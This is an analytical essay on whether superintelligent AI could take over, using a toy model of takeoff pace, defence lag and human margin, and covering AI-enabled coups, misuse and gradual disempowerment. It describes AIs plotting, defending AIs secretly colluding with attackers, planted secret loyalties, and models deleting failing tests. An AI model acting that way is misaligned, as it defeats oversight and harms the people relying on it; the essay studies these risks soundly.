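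The most common pessimistic argument, which appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. In another 11 chains, speakers argued that technology was outpacing human oversight. On the optimistic side, 10 speakers in 10 chains denied that there was a credible near-term path to superintelligence. In 6 chains, speakers argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because people design it and it does not evolve.

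These optimistic arguments are about whether superintelligence will arrive soon and what goals it would have. Both are compatible with it being able to take over. The leading pessimistic argument is also mostly about goals, and seems to rest on the assumption that the AI would be able to achieve them. But the counts cannot show how common threshold scepticism is, even among the podcast's guests, because nobody asked them about it. The two sides used about 70 mechanisms in total, and some of the less common ones concern ability.

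The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argued that defences would keep up because AI would improve gradually, people could use good AIs against rogue ones, and breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The study compares his argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. It finds three root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of technological countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so discussing values would not bring them closer.

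### Where the threshold sceptic fits

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) also try to classify the ways humanity might survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each of their four survival stories makes one premise false. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because scientific barriers stop it or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, extremely powerful AIs don't destroy humanity, either because their goals keep them from doing so or because people reliably detect and disable those that would otherwise destroy it.

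Threshold sceptics don't fully fit any of these stories. Their view doesn't depend on scientific barriers, a ban or any claim about AI's goals. The closest story is the one in which people detect and disable dangerous AIs, because reliable defences can keep AIs from having a substantial chance of success. But Ball expects takeover to fail even without safeguards designed for AI. His view requires a fifth story, in which AIs become extremely intelligent but never powerful enough to take over.

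Another way to classify people is by how they expect AI to change the balance of power. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find three views in experts' public statements. On the "dominance" view, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. On the "extinction" view, humanity loses control of superintelligence and becomes extinct or permanently disempowered. On the "replacement" view, AI does much of people's work but does not overturn the existing economic and political order.

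Supporters of the dominance and extinction views agree that superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat the rest of the world, but disagree about whether its makers could control it. Someone who holds the dominance view may therefore give a low probability of AI takeover while being almost certain that AI will be capable of one. Threshold sceptics are closest to the replacement view, but many supporters of that view also expect slower progress in AI, so its popularity would be a poor measure of how common threshold scepticism is.

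The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by an international group of experts, treats loss of control as a serious possibility on which experts disagree widely. Some consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences could be. The report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. That judgement predates the Hugging Face incident and concerns AI well short of superintelligence, so it is compatible with either side's view of the threshold.

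### A question for a survey

None of these forecasts, counts or classifications gives a probability that AIs will be able to take over once superintelligence exists. Scott Alexander has put probabilities on the gap before his point of no return, but they are one person's judgement. A survey could ask:

> Suppose that by 2050 there is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. What is the probability that, at some time before 2100, a set of AI systems will exist that would have at least a 25% chance of gaining decisive, lasting power over humanity against its will, if they tried together? Assume the defences and the other AIs that you expect to exist at that time. Ignore whether the AIs would want to try.

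The survey should repeat the question with no time limit, because with an end date, someone who expects AI to reach the threshold in 2450 would be mistaken for a sceptic. It should also ask what would happen if the same AIs faced only today's defences. A respondent who answers 95% for today's defences and 20% for future ones is relying on defences to improve, while one who answers 5% to both doubts that intelligence brings enough power.

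Respondents should then estimate the other three probabilities, see the product, and be able to revise any answer. People like Blake would at least learn where their estimates conflict.

Events may never settle the question, because AIs might be able to take over and never try. FRI faced a milder version of this problem when defining AI that exceeds humans in most domains, and decided to count it as achieved once more than 60% of a panel of economists agreed. A panel of specialists in security, AI and military logistics could similarly judge whether the AIs of a given year were able to take over, ideally after exercises in which one team plans a takeover and another tries to stop it. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's verdict, which could be wrong but would allow their forecasts to be scored.

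## How the answer changes what the pace of takeoff matters for

The pace of takeoff matters for different reasons depending on whether the threshold is fixed, moves with society's defences or does not exist.

### A model with invented units

A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose a single score measures how capable the most advanced AI is, and the score rises by *g* points a year, where *g* is 15 at a moderate pace and 60 at a fast pace. The points are imaginary, and none of the model's figures are estimates.

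If the threshold is fixed at *K* points above today's AI, AI reaches it after *K*/*g* years. If *K* is 45, this takes three years at the moderate pace and nine months at the fast one. AI reaches the threshold at either pace, but the date matters a lot to anyone trying to prepare. A research programme that needed two years would finish a year before AI reached the threshold at the moderate pace, but would be less than half done by then at the fast one.

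When the threshold moves, the outcome depends on the attackers' lead. If the defenders' AI is as good as the attackers' AI was *L* years ago (the defence lag), the attackers are *gL* points ahead. Humans may also have a further margin of *m* points because they already own the power stations, command the armies and have the law on their side. AI then crosses the threshold only if *gL* is greater than *m*. With a four-month lag and a 10-point margin, AI never crosses at the moderate pace, where the lead is 5 points, but does cross at the fast pace, where the lead is 20 points.

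The threshold is 30 points of progress a year. If progress suddenly accelerated from 15 points a year to 60, the lead would start to grow at once and pass 10 points after about six weeks. People could keep the lead from passing 10 points by holding progress below 30 points a year or by cutting the lag to less than two months.

If there is no threshold, no value of *g* leads to takeover.

| | 15 points a year | 60 points a year | What pace determines |
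|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | AI reaches it after three years | AI reaches it after nine months | When |
| Moving threshold, loyal defending AIs | AI never reaches it | AI reaches it | Whether |
| Moving threshold, disloyal defending AIs | AI reaches it after three years | AI reaches it after nine months | When |
| No threshold | No takeover | No takeover | Nothing about takeover |

In the third row, the defending AIs secretly side with the attackers, so people gain nothing by upgrading them, however short the lag. People are left with the defences they can manage without those AIs, which stay at a fixed level. If that level is 45 points above today's AI, AI can take over after three years at the moderate pace, even though the defenders always seem to be only 5 points behind.

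Distrust can have a similar effect even if the AIs are loyal. If people need a year to check whether a new model is safe to rely on, the real lag is a year. The lead at the moderate pace is then 15 points instead of 5, which is more than the margin.

The model is crude. It reduces AI ability to one number, although an AI might be superhuman at hacking and poor at running a factory. It treats the threshold as sharp, although any takeover attempt would have only some chance of success. It leaves out whether AIs would try to take over, and it assumes that the pace, the margin and the lag all stay constant.

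The margin could shrink if people hand more of the economy and the armed forces to AI. If it fell by one point a year, AI would reach the threshold after about five years even at the moderate pace. So a slow takeoff keeps people safe only if they don't give away their advantages in the meantime.

The lag might shrink as AI progress speeds up, because AI could help defenders install new systems. If a fourfold increase in pace also cut the lag to a quarter, the lead would stay at 5 points and pace would stop mattering, even with a moving threshold. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that companies are slow to adopt computers partly because they need specialists to set them up, and that an advanced AI could do that work itself and train the staff. But he also thinks regulation could delay adoption for years. He gives a 50% chance that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able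 to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. He expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields sooner than that. If he is right, many defenders will be using old AI or none when superhuman AI arrives, and faster progress would leave them further behind.

### Disagreements about risk that are really about pace

Cotra argues in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that most disagreement about AI risk comes from different views about takeoff speed. She supposes that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and asks how many years' worth of progress in physical technology, measured at the old human pace, the world would then make each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.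 Even on what she calls a slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most people who aren't worried think automation would speed up research only modestly, or would merely stop it from slowing down.

Such people may not be threshold sceptics. In the model, they could accept that the attackers would win with a lead of 20 points but doubt that anyone will ever have one. Cotra thinks a country with a six-month lead in AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if those six months produced a centuries-long lead in weapons. If technology kept advancing at its usual speed, six months would matter very little. Someone whose scepticism depends on slow progress should therefore become much more worried if progress speeds up. Ball would have less reason to change his mind, because he relies on obstacles that he thinks no amount of intelligence can remove.

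Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite view, writing in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's website, that takeoff speed does not affect the outcome. They think AI is fairly likely to improve itself at unprecedented speed, but their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans.

They do think the *possibility* of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon, because small changes can have sudden effects. Under the same physics, a nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and grows exponentially if each produces slightly more. Human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet humans went to the moon. Nobody knows whether AI is close to a similar jump, so waiting until AI is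 slightly better than people at everything might leave almost no time to act.

If the threshold is fixed, they are right that AI reaches it at any pace. If the threshold moves, they are right only if the defending AIs are disloyal or the lag is too long at every plausible pace. Since they doubt that engineers can make superhuman AI loyal using anything like current methods, they can reasonably treat the threshold as fixed. But their claim about speed then depends on their pessimism about alignment, so someone who thinks that more time would produce loyal AIs can't accept that claim.

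### The three-year window

Other researchers who take AI takeover seriously think time would make a large difference. They expect AIs roughly as good as human experts to exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. During those years, the danger would become more obvious, particularly to staff at AI companies. Researchers could study misaligned AIs that were too weak to take over, and use millions of copies of human-level AI for safety research. People could also give human-level AIs the jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's position thought a three-year window would make takeover about a third as likely, and that leaving this window out of the story was misleading.

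A defender of their position replied with a story about dragons that restates their main argument, that methods tested on weak AIs have to work on strong ones. In the story, whether a baby dragon takes a day or a decade to become strong enough to burn down the city, people then have to control it with what they learned while it was harmless. The problem remains even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at different rates.

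The critic accepted that people would have to take this step but denied that they would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there. So anyone who expects failure has to explain why the particular change from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can would make safety methods fail, not just point out that conditions will change.

When AIs start to plot against people matters. A human can be clever enough to plot against a colleague but nowhere near able to overpower humanity, so AIs might start plotting long before they could take over. Suppose they start plotting at 30 points above today's level and can take over at 45. At the moderate pace, researchers would have a year to catch and study plotting AIs, but at the fast pace they would have only three months. AIs might instead start plotting only after they had become much better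 than people at everything. In that case, people could use very capable AIs that weren't yet plotting to help solve the problem.

The defender thought people would waste the opportunity. If there were two dozen relevant differences between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can, observant researchers might see early signs of twelve and correctly predict another six, which would leave six surprises. The defender also thought that companies would not stop to fix everything they found. AI models were already cheating on programming tests by deleting the tests they failed, and nobody had halted development to fix the problem.

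The critic has the stronger argument on whether speed can affect the outcome. Extra time gives people a chance to make the defending AIs loyal, which could keep a moving threshold from becoming a fixed one, and to make AIs less likely to attempt a takeover. But the defender is right that extra time guarantees neither. Alexander estimates that the risk is 20 percentage points lower with a good safety team that has plenty of computing power and several years than with a mediocre team that its company rushes. His estimate combines the effects of time, money and skill, so it doesn't show how much time alone would help.

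### The deadline comes before the takeover

Even if the threshold is fixed and AI is three years from reaching it, people may not have three years to act. As Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the date that matters for planning is when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This is his version of the point of no return, and it might come years before AIs control anything. He gives three examples:

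- A company has a superhuman AI that it has not yet released and does not know how to align. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The resulting AIs might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop them any more.
- Weak, specialised AIs are spread through the economy and improving faster than safety methods. They make so much money that politicians cannot slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.
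- AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

Suppose that in the model, changing course takes a year because governments have to agree on rules and companies have to follow them. With a fixed threshold 45 points away, people would have to start within two years at the moderate pace, and would have had to start three months ago at the fast pace.

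In Kokotajlo's first example, a slower takeoff would clearly help, since it would give more time to persuade the competitors. It might not help in the other two, because AI needs time to spread through an economy and attract political protection. After a slow takeoff, people might face a less capable AI but a much stronger lobby defending it. Counting the years until AI reaches some level of ability would then be misleading about how much time was left.

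The weakness of these two examples is that political conditions can change back. A government that refuses to regulate AI this year may agree to after an election or a disaster, whereas nobody can undo the release of a superintelligence that has already taken over. Kokotajlo allows that influence may fade gradually over several years and that the process may already have begun. There may therefore be no single date when it is lost, and people who think that date has passed could easily give up too soon.

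### Alexander's estimates

Alexander is unusual in having published probabilities for how long people would have. In June 2026 he estimated the gap between AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his own point of no return. He made similar estimates for AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and for a milestone he names after Bostrom, AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories.

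| Gap between AGI and | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| "Bostromian" superintelligence | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander's remaining 25% covers futures in which humans can still stop a hostile AI 50 years after AGI. AI might reach the point of no return later in some of these futures, after 60 or 200 years, and never in others. He doesn't say how he would divide the 25%, so his figures imply at most a 25% chance that AI never reaches that point.

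The true figure for threshold scepticism could be much lower, because Alexander also gives a 25% chance that Bostromian superintelligence takes at least 50 years. If the two figures mostly cover the same futures, people stay safe in them because AI stops improving, not because superintelligence is too weak to take over. The estimates are also rough. He calls the last row a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply" some of his other numbers, and all his estimates assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research.

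The wide range is still useful. He gives a one-in-four chance to a gap of less than three years, which might not be long enough to negotiate a treaty, let alone replace a country's ventilation. He gives the same chance to a gap of between 10 and 50 years, during which governments would change several times and defenders could rebuild a great deal. Someone who shares these estimates should want some measures that work within months and others that take decades. He thinks the point could come early if AI became superhuman at persuasion first, since it could then convince people not to stop it, or late if AI spreads slowly through the economy.

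He also gives a 50% chance that there will be a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning a specific AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as terrorism did after 9/11 or Covid-19 did in March 2020. One could happen if an AI that controlled something important tried to do harm while people could still stop it, either out of foolishness or because it expected its developer to replace it. But people may be slow to put unreliable AIs in charge of anything dangerous, and a superintelligence still inside a laboratory would probably be clever enough to wait. Companies and journalists could also dismiss smaller accidents as ordinary bugs.

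Whether a slow takeoff makes a warning more likely depends on what causes warnings. If the chance of a warning were a constant 20% each year, people would have a 49% chance of getting one during the three years of the moderate fixed-threshold case, but only 15% during the nine months of the fast one. If warnings instead came when AI reached particular levels of ability, a fast takeoff would include just as many, but people would have less time to respond to each one.

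### What remains if AIs can never take over

A threshold sceptic can ignore all these deadlines for takeover. But even if AIs never form a coalition, AI could help a few people seize power, help criminals or terrorists do great damage, or leave most people with little influence over their own societies.

#### Coups by people who control AI

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. First, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to him. Even dictators currently need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AIs that obeyed one person would remove this check, and striking workers would lose their leverage if AIs could do their jobs. Second, the head of an AI company could secretly order its AIs to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors,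 until secretly loyal AIs were running military robots. Third, a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a political campaign.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes a military coup, which is sudden and illegal, from an executive coup, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on his own power by filling courts and parliament with loyalists. An executive coup may have no single moment when people know they have to resist. A military coup can succeed against a popular government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that Chilean president Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44% in March 1973, and the army overthrew him six months later.

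An AI-assisted coup is much easier than the global AI takeover that sceptics doubt. The leader may already have legal authority, money, and people to run the power stations. The plotters only have to defeat the other forces in one country, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the military from intervening. The danger also doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, since perfectly obedient AIs would help with a coup if told to.

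Alexander's main objection is that a coup by a company would require an implausible conspiracy. The chief executive would need help from people on the alignment team and from security staff whose job is to notice unauthorised changes to the AI. He compares this with a hospital executive trying to get doctors to kill his political enemies. He finds a coup by a government scarier, but thinks the public in the United States would have many chances to discover and prevent it.

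This is a good objection as long as people do the company's alignment and security work. It gets weaker as the company automates that work, because AIs that obey the chief executive don't need to be persuaded. The best time to prevent a coup is therefore before the work is automated. Forethought recommends that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

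Pace matters here for much the same reason as with a moving threshold. A lead makes a coup easier, and the size of that lead depends on how fast AI improves and how long others take to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company could also make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing enormous numbers of patents or shaping regulations in its own favour.

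Scepticism about AI takeover also makes preventing coups a higher priority. In a discussion of Forethought's report, one participant pointed out that anyone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover has to be careful about measures that prevent coups but make AI takeover more likely. That concern doesn't apply if AI can't take over.

#### Misuse

The usual example of catastrophic misuse is a person who gets an AI's help in making a biological weapon. Such a person needs much less than an AI coalition would, because he doesn't have to hold power afterwards or keep data centres running. In the model, this means the defenders' margin is smaller. If it were 3 points instead of 10, the 5-point lead at the moderate pace would already be enough for an attack to succeed. A world permanently safe from AI takeover could therefore still be vulnerable to misuse, and slowing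 AI or getting defences to people sooner would help.

Alexander expects companies to train their own models very thoroughly not to help with such weapons. He also expects governments to ban open models after the first warning shot, unless these models have already become too expensive to release. But a ban can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and if the warning shot is itself a pandemic, the ban will come too late for its victims. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect humanity to survive than to expect few deaths.

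#### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. It could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

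Competition could lead people to hand control to AIs even if nobody wanted that result. Suppose one company tells its AIs to make it as powerful as possible, and another does the same but insists that humans stay in charge. If the more powerful company survives, it will probably be the first one, and humans will no longer be running it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes such voluntary handovers as a major problem even in worlds that survive other threats from AI.

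The main objection is that powerful people are usually good at keeping power. Shareholders, directors and ministers could ask AIs how a proposed change would affect their position, and reject any change that would leave them powerless. If AIs really served the people they worked for, some humans would stay in charge. One commenter on the essay *Gradual Disempowerment* expected power to end up with a few humans or with misaligned AIs. Rule by a few humans would be little comfort to everyone else, but it would be closer to a coup than to all of humanity losing control.

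In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors replied that even fully aligned personal AIs would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. Who is right depends largely on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep humans in charge. If it reduced a company's profits by 1%, the law could require it of everyone at little cost. If a board needed a day to make decisions that its rivals' AIs made in seconds, companies and countries would be under much more pressure to cheat.

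Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as passive. These scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out protests, strikes and political conflict that might slow AI down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers striking in 2023 demanded rules on AI. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely. But he thinks the worst disruption might come from people's reactions to the AI they expect, before it exists.

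He is probably right that people would resist, but he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance would also get harder over time. Writers can win a strike because studios need their scripts, and they would lose that bargaining power if AI could write scripts equally well. A slow transition would therefore help only if people used their influence while they still had it.

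People can rely on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a country whose hospitals and banks depended on AI would not be disempowered if its voters could still replace the systems and the people responsible for them.

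It is hard to believe fully in gradual disempowerment and also be certain that no AI coalition could ever take over. If AIs ran the economy, the police and the armed forces, and humans could not regain control, those AIs would seem to have most of what a takeover requires. A strict threshold sceptic can hold both views by arguing that the AIs could never act together, or that companies and governments still controlled by a few humans would have the power. Otherwise, the sceptic has to expect people to stop the process before it is complete.

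#### Whether to slow down

Slowing AI would help with some of these problems but could make others worse. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, if fully automated AI research arrives later, society has more time to prepare for the challenges, but authoritarian countries are likely to control more of the future. Forethought judges that efforts to prevent AI takeover probably achieve most if that automation arrives within 2–10 years, while efforts to make the future better in other ways achieve most if it takes more than 10. Someone certain that AIs can never take over would therefore have less reason to concentrate on short timelines and more reason to worry about who gains power if democracies slow down and their rivals don't.
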